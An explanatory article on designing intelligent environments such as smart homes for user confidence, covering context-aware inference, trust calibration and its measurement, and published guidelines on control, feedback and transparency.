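# User confidence in intelligent environments: reliability, transparency and trust as design goals

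## What intelligent environments are and why people may not trust them

An intelligent environment is a physical space whose sensors, software and devices act together to support the people in it. The space can be a home, an office, a hospital ward or a street, and the support ranges from switching on a lamp to calling for help after a fall. Much of this support happens without anyone asking for it, so people who live or work there depend on decisions that they didn't make and often can't see. Researchers have long wondered what would lead people to trust such an environment and whether it would deserve their trust. One proposal is to design for "user confidence", meaning interaction that makes the system seem reliable and understandable enough for people to build trust in it.

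*Intelligent Environments*, a 2013 manifesto for the field by Augusto, Callaghan and colleagues, uses "smart environment" for a space full of sensing devices, "ambient intelligence" for the software that sensibly assists people there in their daily lives, and "intelligent environment" for the combination of the two. Many other writers use all three terms for much the same thing.

### One home over a day

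An imaginary flat with one occupant has a sensor strip under the mattress, motion detectors in the hall and living room, a contact switch on the front door, and a small computer that controls the heating, lamps and lock. At twenty to seven the strip detects restless movement. The software treats this as a sign of waking and turns on the heating. At half past eight the front door opens and closes, and the motion detectors stop picking up movement. Ten minutes later the software classes the flat as empty, lowers the heating and locks the door. The occupant has given no instructions all morning and has had no reason to think about the system.

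At three she comes home with a fever and lies down on the sofa under a blanket. The detectors pick up no movement for ten minutes, so the software classes the flat as empty again and the lamps go out. She waves an arm and they come back on, but ten minutes later they go out again. Every sensor works and the software runs as written, but the inference is wrong because a motion detector can't distinguish a still person from an empty room. From the sofa, she can't tell whether the cause is this wrong inference, a loose wire, a dying lamp or a forgotten timer. She can observe only the system's action, not the sensing and inference that led to it.

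Computer scientists call the circumstances that feed the inference "context". In *Understanding and Using Context*, Dey gave the standard definition of context as any information that characterises the situation of a person, place or object relevant to the interaction between a user and an application. In his example of an indoor tour guide on a handheld device, the weather isn't context because the visitors are inside, but the presence of companions is, because it may change which exhibits are worth seeing. Dey calls a system context-aware if it uses context to provide relevant information or services, where relevance depends on what the user is trying to do. This is hard to determine, because the sensors in the flat can detect that a door closed at three o'clock but not that she came home to rest.

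Her behaviour that day also served as input, though she did not intend it to. Schmidt's *Implicit Human Computer Interaction Through Context* defines implicit interaction as an action that a person performs mainly for another purpose but that a computer system takes as input. His example is a rubbish bin that scans the bar codes of whatever people throw away and compiles a suggested shopping list. Someone who drops in an empty can is only getting rid of it, but the list is based on the guess, often correct, that people will want to replace what they discard. When a system misinterprets implicit input, the person may not know that she gave any input, let alone which of her movements counted, whereas someone who gives an explicit command can at least compare it with the result.

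Schmidt's group in Karlsruhe built a necktie to help other devices judge when to interrupt the wearer. It had one microphone near the throat, another pointing outwards, and a motion sensor that measured acceleration. The software applied simple statistics to about four seconds of data at a time to decide whether the wearer or somebody else was speaking, and whether the wearer was standing, walking or running. It told these apart reliably in the group's trials. However, a device would still have to guess from this information whether a silent, walking person would welcome a phone call.

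### Rules and learned models

Software can turn sensor readings into actions in two main ways. In the older one, a person writes the rule. Schmidt gives an example for a handheld organiser with a pen. A picture covers the notes on the display if, for three seconds, the device is on or in the user's hand and the user is neither alone nor touching the screen with the pen. The rule protects private notes from onlookers, but it would also cover them when the owner deliberately hands the device to a colleague, which whoever wrote the rule may not have intended. Dey concedes that designers can't foresee everything individual users need, and that the users themselves are best placed to adapt the system.

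Still, a hand-written rule is more or less a sentence, so someone who wants to know what happened can read it, find the condition that misfired and change it. In the flat, that could mean adding a sensor under the sofa cushion.

The other way is to let the software estimate the pattern from records of past behaviour. Given several months of door, motion and temperature readings, a learned model might estimate that the flat is almost certainly empty at three on a weekday afternoon. Augusto and colleagues want environments to learn from experience so that nobody has to keep reprogramming them, and such a model can pick up habits that the occupant has never noticed in herself. However, its rule consists of many numerical settings that no occupant could read and that may change as new data come in. It can also go wrong on unusual days. The feverish occupant has hardly ever been at home at that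 hour, so a learned model could be more certain of the wrong answer than the ten-minute rule was.

Ball, Callaghan and Gardner wrote in *Achieving Human-Agent Teamwork In eHealth Based Pervasive Intelligent Environments* that most digital homes built for research left configuration either entirely to their users or entirely to autonomous software. They doubted that either extreme suits everyone, especially in health care, where a person's needs can change considerably over time.

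By late 2026 the most prominent home systems had added large language models, a newer kind of learned model that lets people make requests in ordinary speech. *Google Gemini Vs. Alexa Plus* (Roepel, 2026) names Google's Gemini and Amazon's Alexa+ as the two market leaders among AI home assistants. Alexa+ now comes free with Amazon's Prime subscription. *Google rolls out an update that finally tightens the screws on Gemini* (Diaz, 2026) reports that Google issued a major repair that autumn because Gemini's home version was struggling.

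### Technology that disappears

The founders of the field hoped that people would stop noticing any of this machinery. Weiser's (1991) *The Computer for the 21st Century* opens with the claim that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear". His research group at Xerox PARC foresaw hundreds of small computers in every room, as unremarkable as the wires in the walls. He compared them to the electric motors in a car of his day. There were twenty-two, and a driver who paid close attention might notice each one start, but would have no reason to.

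Ten years later, an advisory group to the European Commission took up the same hope under the name of ambient intelligence. Its report, *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001), describes surroundings that recognise different individuals and respond in a "seamless, unobtrusive and often invisible way". In one scenario, a business traveller called Maria enters a hotel room for the first time, and the temperature, lighting and choice of music adapt to her.

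The comparison with motors is limited. A windscreen-wiper motor does one thing when the driver switches it on, while the software in Maria's room decides what she would like, based on information she may not know it has. If it decides badly, she cannot correct it until she finds out that it made a decision and what it based that decision on. The system is easy to ignore when it works well because it is unobtrusive, but this also makes its mistakes harder to correct.

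Weiser argued that things vanish from attention when people have learned them thoroughly, as a literate adult takes in a street sign without consciously reading it. The sign is still there, so anyone in doubt can stop and read it letter by letter. A sensor behind a ceiling panel was never in view, so nobody has learned it and nobody can go back and check it. Concealment therefore leaves people unable to correct a mistake, as they could with something they overlook only because it is familiar.

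Weiser's machines still leave some decisions to people. In the best-known episode of his article, an alarm clock detects the restless movements of a woman named Sal and asks her "coffee?", and the coffee follows when she mumbles yes. The clock uses implicit input to decide when to ask, then waits for an explicit answer. Weiser also warned that a single rogue device in such a room could record everything that went on there.

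The manifesto by Augusto and colleagues has the same tension. Under its nine principles, an environment should act autonomously and leave people's surroundings and routines as they were, yet "the user is in command and the computer obeys". Users should be able to refuse advice, undo what the system did and disconnect it, but it is hard to undo an action they never noticed. The manifesto predicts that people who get too much help, or the wrong kind, will soon switch the system off.

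Writers in this tradition often use "transparent" to mean that people don't notice a system. In discussions of trust, the word means nearly the opposite, that people can find out what the system senses, what it is doing, what it will do next, and why.

### The enchanted house and the haunted house

Corno (2018), in *User Expectations in Intelligent Environments*, compares an enchanted castle with a haunted one. In both, doors open by themselves, music starts from nowhere, and objects act on their own. Corno observes that very similar intelligent systems could power the two buildings, and he attributes the whole difference to the occupants' perception. In the enchanted castle people expect and welcome what happens, while in the haunted one it happens against their will and they feel trapped.

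The image is an analogy rather than a finding, and it combines two different conditions. An occupant may not *expect* an action, or she may not *want* it. An explanation can fix the first. If the feverish occupant learns that the system treats a room as empty after ten minutes without movement, she will understand why the living room went dark. She still doesn't want to lie in the dark, so she needs a way to overrule the system or a better rule.

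Corno's example from a real smart home shows that a house can seem haunted even when every control is in plain sight. The designers wanted full automation with no barriers to accessibility, and they gave every function its own physical button on the wall. The buttons sat in rows beside each door, in groups of three with no evident logic, on plaques whose colours had nothing to do with their purpose. Someone later added icons, but they were small and confusing. People still couldn't tell what would happen when they pressed a button, and in the end the residents taped "don't touch" labels over some of the buttons so that they could concentrate on the few they needed.

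Corno partly blames the field's priorities for this. In an earlier study, he and a colleague asked people what they would request from an intelligent home, and the answers were mostly about chores: security, heating and lighting, cleaning, and tidying. The products on sale offered entertainment and remote control of inessential devices. Corno also reviewed the titles, abstracts and keywords of 395 papers from three of the field's journals. Most mentioned users, but only a small minority involved them in design, testing or experiments. This method will miss some user studies that only the full papers describe, but it would have to miss a great many to change this finding.

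For *From Rights to Rites*, Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 designers, developers and researchers who work on smart-home products at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They conclude that in many of these products' failures, the system behaves as its makers designed it but still strikes the household as intrusive or disrespectful. The same unprompted offer of help can come across as care in one home and as interference in another. Because these accounts come from the makers, they reflect the complaints and cancellations that reach a company more than the experience of households that put up with a device in silence.

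### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on workplace machinery, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as letting the system act without checking or overriding it. The two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. Someone may trust an automatic blind and close it by hand because that is quicker, and a tenant may rely on a door lock that she distrusts because the landlord fitted no other.

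Calibration is how well a person's trust matches what the system can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short of them. In one of their examples of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In an example of distrust, some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Nobody in a home has the job of watching the automation, as a ship's crew does, so poor calibration may go unnoticed for longer.

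Smart beds are an example of people trusting a device too much. In October 2025 a failure at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing over the internet, disrupted Eight Sleep's smart beds. According to The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leaves Eight Sleep smart beds stuck and overheating* (2025), some got stuck upright, others overheated, and customers demanded offline controls. An owner who had assumed that a bed costing over $2,000 would keep working without a distant data centre had trusted it beyond its capabilities. Too little trust is less likely to make the news. An example would be a man who still reaches for the switch every night because his hall light once failed to come on, even though an electrician replaced the faulty sensor years ago.

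Trust can also be well placed for one function and badly placed for another, which Lee and See call functional specificity. The occupant of the flat might sensibly leave the heating to the software and check the front door herself. To do that, she needs more than a general impression that the flat is clever. She has to know something about how each part works and how often it fails.

The European scenarios describe an office worker, Dimitrios, who lacks that knowledge. He wears a device that answers his calls, including his wife's, in an imitation of his voice. He partly programmed it at the start and meant to update it from time to time, but never did. He still feels confident in it and lets it decide which of his wife's calls are urgent enough to reach him.

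## What user confidence means and how it is measured

A user may feel confident in a device that answers his calls, even though he hasn't updated it since he set it up. Whether this means the design has succeeded depends on what "confidence" means. *Designing for user confidence in intelligent environments* (Corno, Guercio and colleagues, 2015) proposed "user confidence" as a design goal. It defined this as a property of systems that offer interactions "that create the perception of a reliable and understandable intelligent system", with transparent behaviour and with actions on which users can build trust.

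### Reliability as occupants meet it

Engineers call a system reliable if it performs to its specification under the conditions and for the period that the specification covers. Corno and colleagues extend this definition to the people in the building. An intelligent environment has many layers, from sensors and networks to software and interfaces, and different specialists tend to work on each. Its reliability depends on all the layers together, including the top one, where occupants interact with the system. Corno and colleagues conclude that the system must perform to its specification for occupants too, which they take to mean that occupants can understand and predict what it does. People who can't will perceive the environment as unpredictable or even unreliable, and "will wish themselves out".

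Occupants have expectations of a system rather than a specification for it. When the lamps went out on the feverish occupant of the flat, the software followed its rule, and an engineer reading the log would have found no fault. But the occupant expected the lamps to stay on while she was at home, and saw them fail twice. Corno and colleagues treat the match between what a system does and what its users expect as an aspect of reliability that designers often neglect.

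Lee and See report in their review of research on workplace automation that people can lose trust in automation that doesn't match their expectations, even when it performs well. In experiments they review, a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant error, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. By that logic, occupants could get used to a thermostat that always runs two degrees too warm more easily than to one that is unpredictably half a degree too warm or too cold.

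Expectations can also be wrong. For example, a tenant may assume that his smoke alarm detects carbon monoxide. Replacing it with one that does would remove the mismatch, but so would a label explaining that it detects only smoke. The 2015 definition does not specify whether the system or the expectation should change.

In a footnote, Corno and colleagues describe user confidence as a subset of the usual concept of "confidence", which concerns the correct and reliable behaviour of a mission-critical system. Engineers gain confidence in a system such as railway signalling from tests and calculations, and its safety does not depend on what passengers think of it. "Subset" isn't quite right, because it implies that every system with user confidence also behaves correctly, whereas the definition requires only that people perceive the system as reliable. The two properties overlap, but a system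 can have either one alone.

The authors use "transparent" in two senses. They call Energy@Home, an electricity monitor that more than 50 households tried for over a year, "transparent" because it updates its figures automatically and doesn't show its calculations. In the definition, however, the word must mean that people can see what the system is doing, because the authors warn that an environment without transparency will seem unpredictable.

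User confidence lies partly in the mind of the user, so it is odd to call it a property of the system. A heating system may be perfectly clear to the woman who programmed it and baffling to her father, who is staying for the week. People can usually call a chair comfortable without saying for whom, because bodies are alike, but expectations of a house probably vary more than bodies do. The claim that a system has user confidence is therefore incomplete without stating for whom, and after how much use. Corno and colleagues partly allow for this in their twelve guidelines, one of which is to design for all persons and cultures.

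### Seeming reliable

Taken literally, the definition could be met by a system that only seems reliable, which isn't hard to achieve. In a survey of more than 1,400 people that Lee and See describe, the credibility of websites depended heavily on response speed, a listed physical address and photographs of the organisation. Another study found that cool colours and a balanced layout could induce trust. None of these features has any obvious link to how well the system works. Similarly, a home control panel that responded at once and showed a green tick could raise user confidence even if a sensor had failed.

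The definition also requires behaviour to be transparent, which rules out a false tick only if transparency is a fact about the system rather than something people perceive. The wording allows both readings. Even on the first, stricter reading, the requirement covers only faults that show in the system's behaviour. A leak detector under a sink may need to act only once in ten years. Its owner can know exactly what it does, see it do nothing for nine years, and never learn that the battery contact corroded in the second year.

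### Four flats with the same lock

Suppose four flats have the same model of automatic lock, which should lock the front door ten minutes after the last person leaves. The lock fails about once in a thousand departures in Ana's and Boris's flats, but about once in ten in Carla's and David's, where the magnet on each door frame has slipped.

Ana trusts her lock and doesn't think about it on the way to work. Boris doubts his, so he waits and tries the handle, which takes two minutes each time. He finds the door unlocked about once in 1,000 checks, so he spends about 33 hours checking for every failure he catches. Carla trusts her lock as much as Ana does, but her door stays unlocked on about 25 of 250 working days without her knowing. David doubts his lock and checks it as Boris does, but he finds the door unlocked about once in ten checks. He therefore catches a failure for every twenty minutes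 of checking, which most people would think worthwhile.

The 2015 definition counts Ana's and Carla's locks as successes, because both women perceive a reliable system, and Boris's and David's as failures. Yet Carla is in the worst position of the four, because she trusts an unreliable lock. Calibration distinguishes her from Ana: Ana's trust and David's doubt are both well founded, while Carla trusts her lock too much and Boris trusts his too little. Calibration alone isn't enough either, because David's doubt is well founded only because his lock is unreliable. Only Ana's lock meets both criteria. A designer who can't repair Carla's lock should make her trust it less, although the definition would then count the lock as a worse product.

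Parasuraman and Riley called the two mismatches misuse and disuse, terms researchers still use. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly, and Carla is an example. Disuse is the rejection of automation that would have helped. Boris comes close to it, and would be an example if he switched the lock off and went back to his key. Lee and See's rule for designers is "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." They add that making automation simpler and less capable may sometimes be worthwhile if people can then judge when to rely on it.

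In practice, the reliability of locks and the trust of tenants vary by degrees, and there is no agreed point at which a system becomes reliable enough to trust. Lee and See found studies in which trust fell quickly once reliability dropped below 90, 70 or 60 per cent, depending on the system and the setting. They use two further terms, resolution and temporal specificity, for how well trust follows capability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It would be poor if the locks in a building worked anywhere from half the time to nearly always and every tenant trusted them "fairly well". Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time or between situations. The feverish occupant's trust would have this quality if she relied on her presence detectors on ordinary weekdays but not on days when she was lying still.

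### Making the system reliable in fact

In 2018 the journal that had published the definition devoted a special issue to user confidence. Its editorial, *Increasing User Confidence in Intelligent Environments* (Hornos and Rodríguez-Domínguez, 2018), shifts the emphasis from users' perceptions to whether systems work correctly. The editors list bad sensor readings, broken connections and unexpected human behaviour as sources of failure. They count self-driving cars as intelligent environments, and their example of failure is the Uber car that killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona in March 2018. They recommend formal and semi-formal methods from software engineering, in which developers write down exactly what a system should do, model it, and check it by simulation, testing or mathematical verification. They complain that most existing methods cover only some stages of development and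 don't fit together.

The issue's three papers cover a way for phones to exchange data by sound with less risk of eavesdropping, a software framework for adding robots to smart environments, and robotic assistants that guide groups of older people through complicated buildings. The editorial mentions validation of the robot framework and the guidance method, but no measurement of trust.

This adds the requirement that the system work, which the 2015 definition lacks. It would fix Carla's lock. But the editors write as if user confidence follows from correctness, and for Boris it doesn't. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, had operators run a simulated industrial process with automatic controls. Any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced their trust, even if it had no effect on the system's overall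 performance. Verification could show that such a flaw is harmless, but users would still trust the system less because of it.

### How trust in a machine grows

Muir was among the first to study how supervisors of automated systems decide when to step in, and much of the later vocabulary comes from her. She adapted accounts of trust between people. According to Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Muir combined two of them in a grid, with rows from the sociologist Barber's account of what people expect of those they trust and columns from Rempel and colleagues' model of how trust develops in close relationships. Barber's expectations include technical competence and fiduciary responsibility, which is the duty to put somebody else's interests first.

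The columns are predictability, dependability and faith. Predictability is whether a person can anticipate what the machine will do. *Towards Improving Trust in Context-Aware Systems by Displaying System Confidence* (Antifakos, Kern and colleagues, 2005) summarises Muir's view that this depends on how regular the machine's behaviour is, how well the person can judge that regularity, and how stable the surroundings are. A machine that behaves regularly can therefore still be hard to predict if the user misjudges it or the surroundings change. Dependability is trustworthiness over a longer period, and faith is the belief that the machine will stay trustworthy in future, including in new situations.

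Muir expected people to come to trust machines as they do romantic partners, first through predictability, then dependability, then faith. Her experiments with Moray suggested the reverse order. Lee and See's explanation is that the operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they saw it work, so they had grounds for faith but could not yet predict its behavior. Someone who buys a smart lock likewise sees the packaging and brand name before having any record of whether it locks the door reliably.

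For this reason Lee and See replace the stages with three kinds of information that may arrive in any order. Performance is what the automation does and how well it has done so far. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether it is being used as they intended. Trust based on several of these tends to be more robust than trust based on one. Corno and colleagues' definition fits this scheme fairly well, with perceived reliability as performance and understandability as process, but it leaves out purpose, which may matter a great deal in a home. An occupant might find a smart speaker dependable and understand how it works, yet still wonder whether its maker built it to help her or to sell her things.

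Jieun Lee repeated the Muir and Moray experiment on a newly programmed simulation of a milk pasteurising plant, first with twelve male students and later with engineering students, and applied the same model to drivers in a simulator. Dependability was generally the best predictor of overall trust, which contradicted the earlier order. The groups were small, and "dependable" is so close in meaning to "trustworthy" that people would probably rate the two similarly anyway. The finding that trust in a machine doesn't pass through a fixed series of stages still holds.

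Antifakos and colleagues distinguish initial trust, which a person has before using a system, from short-term trust, which forms over the first few interactions, and long-term trust, which develops with continued use. They studied short-term trust because it is easier to measure and because people lose trust easily and regain it slowly. Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, also studied short-term trust, using an online experiment with a simulated smart home. People live with a heating system for years, so results from the first half-hour could overstate or understate their long-term trust. Even workplace studies differ on how longer experience affects trust. Muir and Moray found that it changed operators' trust very little, with a few exceptions, while Jieun Lee found that trust grew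 with use and recovered after a fault once the machine ran without errors.

Use and trust also affect each other. Lee and See describe a loop in which people don't use a system they distrust, so they learn little about what it can do and have no reason to change their minds. The loop is strongest for automation that carries out actions, because people can't observe how well it would have acted while they do the job by hand. People who trust a system monitor it less and can miss its occasional faults, as Carla does. Two tenants with identical locks whose trust differs only slightly on the first day may therefore end up at opposite extremes.

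### What each measure captures and misses

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, only things several steps removed from it. Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs about a system shape trust, which is an attitude towards the system; trust contributes to an intention to rely on it; and that intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Other factors also influence each step. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, likewise distinguishes trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour. The common measures assess different parts of this chain.

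**Questionnaires.** Participants rate their agreement with a series of statements about a system, and researchers combine the answers into a score. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) developed a questionnaire that is still widely used. Asking participants questions is by far the most common method. Halvachi and colleagues tabulate fourteen earlier studies of trust, acceptance and related outcomes, thirteen of which relied on it at least partly. Several questions give a steadier result than one and can separate kinds of trust. Jieun Lee's drivers, for example, rated purpose, process, performance and distrust separately. But participants usually fill in a questionnaire at the end of a session, when they have formed a general impression and have nothing at stake. Questionnaires also measure only the level of trust, so Carla and Ana would give the same answers.

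A single rating question, such as "How much do you trust the lock?", is quick enough to repeat after every event, so researchers can follow trust as it falls and recovers. Lee and See describe an analysis of this kind in which the effect of a fault on trust was largest immediately and then faded exponentially. If a fault first lowers trust by D, the loss remaining after time t is D·e^(−t/τ). A larger time constant τ means that trust adjusts more slowly to the machine's condition. With a τ of one week, 37 per cent of the loss would remain after a week and about 5 per cent after three. The equation accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variation in how operators relied on the automation. A single rating can't show which part of a system it refers to. In Muir and Moray's experiments, distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component but not to independent components,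 and a single rating of the whole plant would not have shown this difference.

Researchers can measure confidence by counting how often people check or reverse what a system did. Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it, which supports this measure. But checking and overriding depend on more than trust in the system. People check more when a mistake would have serious consequences, and less when checking is a nuisance or they are busy. Operators who trust themselves but have little trust in the machine tend to take over, while those with little trust in themselves tend to leave it running. Some people intervene just to see what will happen. Some "checking rates" also measure stated intentions instead of behaviour. In the phone experiment by Antifakos and colleagues, participants watched short videos of everyday situations and marked on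 a scale whether they would check the phone's setting.

**Tests of understanding.** A researcher can ask people to explain a system's rules or predict its next action. In an earlier study, Halvachi's group had people think aloud and sort cards before and after using a simulated smart home, to see whether their mental models had improved. Such tests are the most direct measure of "understandable" in the 2015 definition, and their answers can be marked right or wrong, unlike trust ratings. They don't show whether people trust the system. Someone who learns that the system treats a room as empty after ten minutes without movement understands it better but may reasonably trust it less.

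Manufacturers are probably most interested in whether people still use a system after six months. Halvachi and colleagues describe a critical level of trust below which people refuse automation, so someone may trust a system somewhat but not enough to use it. They measure acceptance separately from trust, because willingness to use a system also depends on how useful and easy to use it seems. People may also keep using a system they don't trust, such as a lock their landlord chose, or stop using one they do trust, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, because they have bought a thick carpet.

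People's reported trust in automation does not always match their behaviour. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency, meaning a general tendency to trust automation, detected 53.4 per cent of automation failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7 per cent. A high score therefore did not indicate careless monitoring. In another experiment, participants said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to leave the automated aids unused.

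A study that measures only trust ratings and how often users check the system can therefore miss a change in which actions they check. Suppose a smart home takes twenty actions in front of each participant, ten right and ten wrong. Without explanations, the average participant checks five of the right actions and five of the wrong ones. With explanations, she checks two of the right actions and eight of the wrong ones, and her trust rating rises from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale. The number of wrong actions she leaves unchecked falls from five to two, but she still checks ten of the twenty actions overall, so a summary might conclude that explanations improved attitudes without affecting behaviour.

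In a different home, the explanations might be well phrased and make the system more likeable without helping people judge it. Trust ratings would again rise from 4 to 5, and participants would still check five right actions and five wrong ones. Both experiments would have the same trust scores and checking rates. To tell them apart, researchers have to record whether the system was right on each occasion and whether the person relied on it.

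## Design guidelines for confidence and transparency

Researchers can test whether people rely on a system at the right moments only after it is built, but designers must decide much earlier what a heating controller should display, when it should ask before acting, and who may overrule it. Several groups have published guidelines for these decisions since 2001. Most recommend keeping occupants in control, but they disagree about whether occupants also need explanations. Hardly any of the advice is based on trials in homes.

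### What a system cannot sense

The earliest set of guidelines came out of a dispute about how to build context-aware systems. Dey and two colleagues had proposed building them from reusable components, some of which would read the sensors and draw the inferences, while applications acted on the results. In their 2001 reply, *Intelligibility and Accountability*, Bellotti and Edwards objected that an application built this way can't explain what it does. If it receives only the conclusion that a room is empty, it can't show a person sitting there the evidence for that conclusion.

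They also doubted that software could ever infer enough about people to act for them, and used the thermostat as an example. An air conditioner can measure a room's temperature, but not whether the room is too hot for the people in it. A woman just back from a run may find her usual setting stifling, and a couple may disagree about the right temperature. This is why heaters and air conditioners have thermostats that people can adjust.

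An ordinary thermostat shows its target temperature. If the target is reasonable but the room is sweltering, the owner can conclude that the cooling has broken down, because she knows roughly how a thermostat works. Bellotti and Edwards contrast this with a thermostat that is in some unknown place or doesn't show its setting. Even if the cooling worked, the owner would struggle to get the temperature she wanted and couldn't tell a fault from a bad setting. Such a system lacks what they call intelligibility, the ability to show its users what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing about it.

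They think sensors can't detect much of the relevant context because people improvise. A person's wishes depend on her mood, her dislikes and how she reads the situation, and no designer can list these in advance. The system can't rely on people to report them either, since users of earlier systems forgot to update even simple facts about themselves, such as whether they were free to talk.

This argument treats missing facts and unknown wishes as the same problem. A sensor that detected breathing would have kept the flat from treating the feverish occupant as absent. But no sensor could have shown whether she wanted the lamps on while she dozed, and she may not have decided. Since 2001, better sensors and learned models have weakened the argument about facts but have had little effect on the argument about wishes. Bellotti and Edwards went further and predicted that systems relying on clever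 interpretation of simple data were "destined to fail", which was too strong. Thermostats that learn a household's routine are now ordinary products, and a guess about someone's wishes can be worth making if it is usually right and easy to undo.

From this they derive four principles. Designers should tell people what the system can do and how it currently understands the situation. At a conference where devices exchange notes automatically, for example, people might want to know whether the devices connect by infrared, which needs a line of sight, or by radio, which reaches anyone nearby. Designers should also provide feedback before an action ("What will happen if I do this?"), during it and after it. Where one person's actions affect another, the system should disclose who is doing what. People should also have control, especially where their interests conflict. Designers may drop a principle,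 but they should do so deliberately.

The essay's case for feedback came from experience with PEPYS, a system that researchers had tried out at EuroPARC, a Xerox laboratory. PEPYS recorded people's activities and drew conclusions about them, many wrong, without giving any feedback. A participant in the evaluation who later co-wrote the essay found out that PEPYS had tracked her movements before she volunteered.

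Disclosure can also upset people. At Apple, a system played sounds whenever somebody opened the public folders on a colleague's computer. The owners had shared these folders voluntarily, but some were disturbed to hear how often strangers went through them. A designer who wanted trust to be well founded, and not just high, would have kept the sounds, because the owners had been more comfortable than they had reason to be.

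### Acting, asking and offering a choice

Bellotti and Edwards foresaw two objections to giving people control. If the system never acts, people have to do all the work that it was supposed to save them, and if it asks about everything, it becomes a nuisance. Their answer is that control means getting the outcome one wants without much effort, whoever does the work. How much the system should do alone depends on how much doubt there is about what the person wants:

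- With slight doubt, the system can act, provided that she can easily correct it.
- With significant doubt, it should propose the action and wait for her to confirm.
- With no real basis for a guess, it should offer her the available choices.

Weiser's alarm clock asks Sal whether she wants coffee, as if there were significant doubt about the answer. Microsoft Word's automatic correction always makes changes as if there were hardly any doubt, so people who dislike a change keep having to undo it.

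The rule doesn't account for how much harm a mistake could do. Suppose a system is 95 per cent sure that a flat is empty. Turning off a lamp on that estimate does little harm, because anyone still there can turn it back on with a wave of the arm. Locking the balcony door could strand someone outside with no way to correct the mistake. The uncertainty is the same in both cases, but only the decision about the lamp is reasonable to leave to the software.

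Members of the public also put control first when researchers asked them. In *User Requirements for Intelligent Home Environments*, Röcker, Janse and colleagues (2005) showed 55 people at six sites in five European countries pictures of a day in the life of an invented family. The participants ranked the functions of the family's home by usefulness and discussed them in groups. One of the most popular functions was asking the parents for permission before their children played a game. Music that started and stopped as people came and went scored low, as did displays of who was at home and where. In the discussions, participants said they feared losing control, having intruders in the network, and becoming lazy or isolated. They also didn't want the system to show who was in which room, because anyone could go and look.

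From the results, Röcker and colleagues wrote sixteen guidelines in six levels of priority, although Corno later counted five levels. The top level has five requirements. The user must always control the system and never the reverse, the system must be secure and protect everyone's privacy, it must add something that existing systems lack, it should not needlessly replace direct contact between people, and the home must stay comfortable. The remaining levels, in descending order, are:

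- giving each person the right information at the right time and place
- saving time on chores, combining the functions of appliances, and saving energy and money
- helping the household to plan, keeping out intruders, and respecting individual preferences and authority over access
- taking account of the local situation
- observing unspoken social rules and protecting people's privacy

Privacy appears at both the top and the bottom of the ranking, so the order is less strict than it looks. Control ranks first partly because parents want a say in which games their children play, but that is control over their children, not over the machine. The group discussions support the control guideline better than the ranking does, because loss of control came up at every site.

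Röcker (2010), in *Socially Dependent Interaction in Smart Spaces*, surveyed people in Germany and the United States about smart offices and found that the social situation significantly affected how much control they wanted. For instance, someone might let a wall display turn on by itself when she is alone but want to switch it on herself when a client is in the room, so a fixed setting would not suit both situations. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), which deals with software agents that carry out tasks for people, recommends that people and agents negotiate who does what instead of keeping fixed roles.

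The guideline "the user must remain in control" also assumes a single user. A couple who disagree about the thermostat can both control it and still disagree. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), a longitudinal study of smart homes, recommends separate permissions for people who live together and differ in authority or interests, as well as physical overrides such as lens covers. A guest can use a lens cover without an account, a password or the host's consent.

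### Twelve guidelines for user confidence

Corno and colleagues based their guidelines on published research. They searched scholarly databases for papers from 2004 to 2014 on user-centred approaches to intelligent environments and sorted them by the role users played. Some studies concentrated on the technology and treated users as components of a system. Others involved users in the design, and a third group looked at users' whole experience, including their families and communities. They found that papers about technology mostly left users out, while papers about users mostly relied on surveys, mock-ups or simple home automation. Few researchers had tested a working intelligent system with the people who would live with it.

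The twelve guidelines fall into five rough groups. The numbers give their original order.

| Concern | Guideline | What designers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 1. People as the driver, technology as the enabler | Involve users from the first phase of a project |
| Method | 9. Learn in and from the field | Try systems in real settings as well as laboratories |
| Control | 4. Balance autonomy with users' will and needs | Give people a sense of control without burdening them with information |
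| Control | 7. Personalisation, security and privacy | Build in protection from the start and make preferences easy to set |
| Occupants | 2. All persons and cultures | Begin with the daily life and culture of the people concerned |
| Occupants | 8. Uncertainty and complexity | Expect conflicting needs, and services that come and go |
| Occupants | 10. Social aspects | Take account of people's need to belong |
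| Interaction | 3. Simple and emotional design | Keep interaction simple and make it emotionally engaging |
| Interaction | 6. The world as the interface | Move from screens and commands to objects, gestures and implicit input |
| Interaction | 11. A single intelligent entity | Design the whole environment instead of isolated devices |
| Purpose | 5. Positive behaviour changes | Help people to see and change habits that harm their health or surroundings |
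| Purpose | 12. New environments and other species | Look beyond the home to places such as parks, and include animals |

Corno and colleagues mark each guideline as concerning users, technology or both, and as applying to design, validation or both. Only the guidelines on autonomy and on personalisation, security and privacy have all four marks. User involvement, the first guideline, has three.

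### The missing guideline on explanations

The same authors define user confidence partly by transparent behaviour, but none of the twelve headings mentions transparency and none of the guidelines has the environment explain what it did. The word "transparent" appears only in the text on privacy, in a list of things that affect trust.

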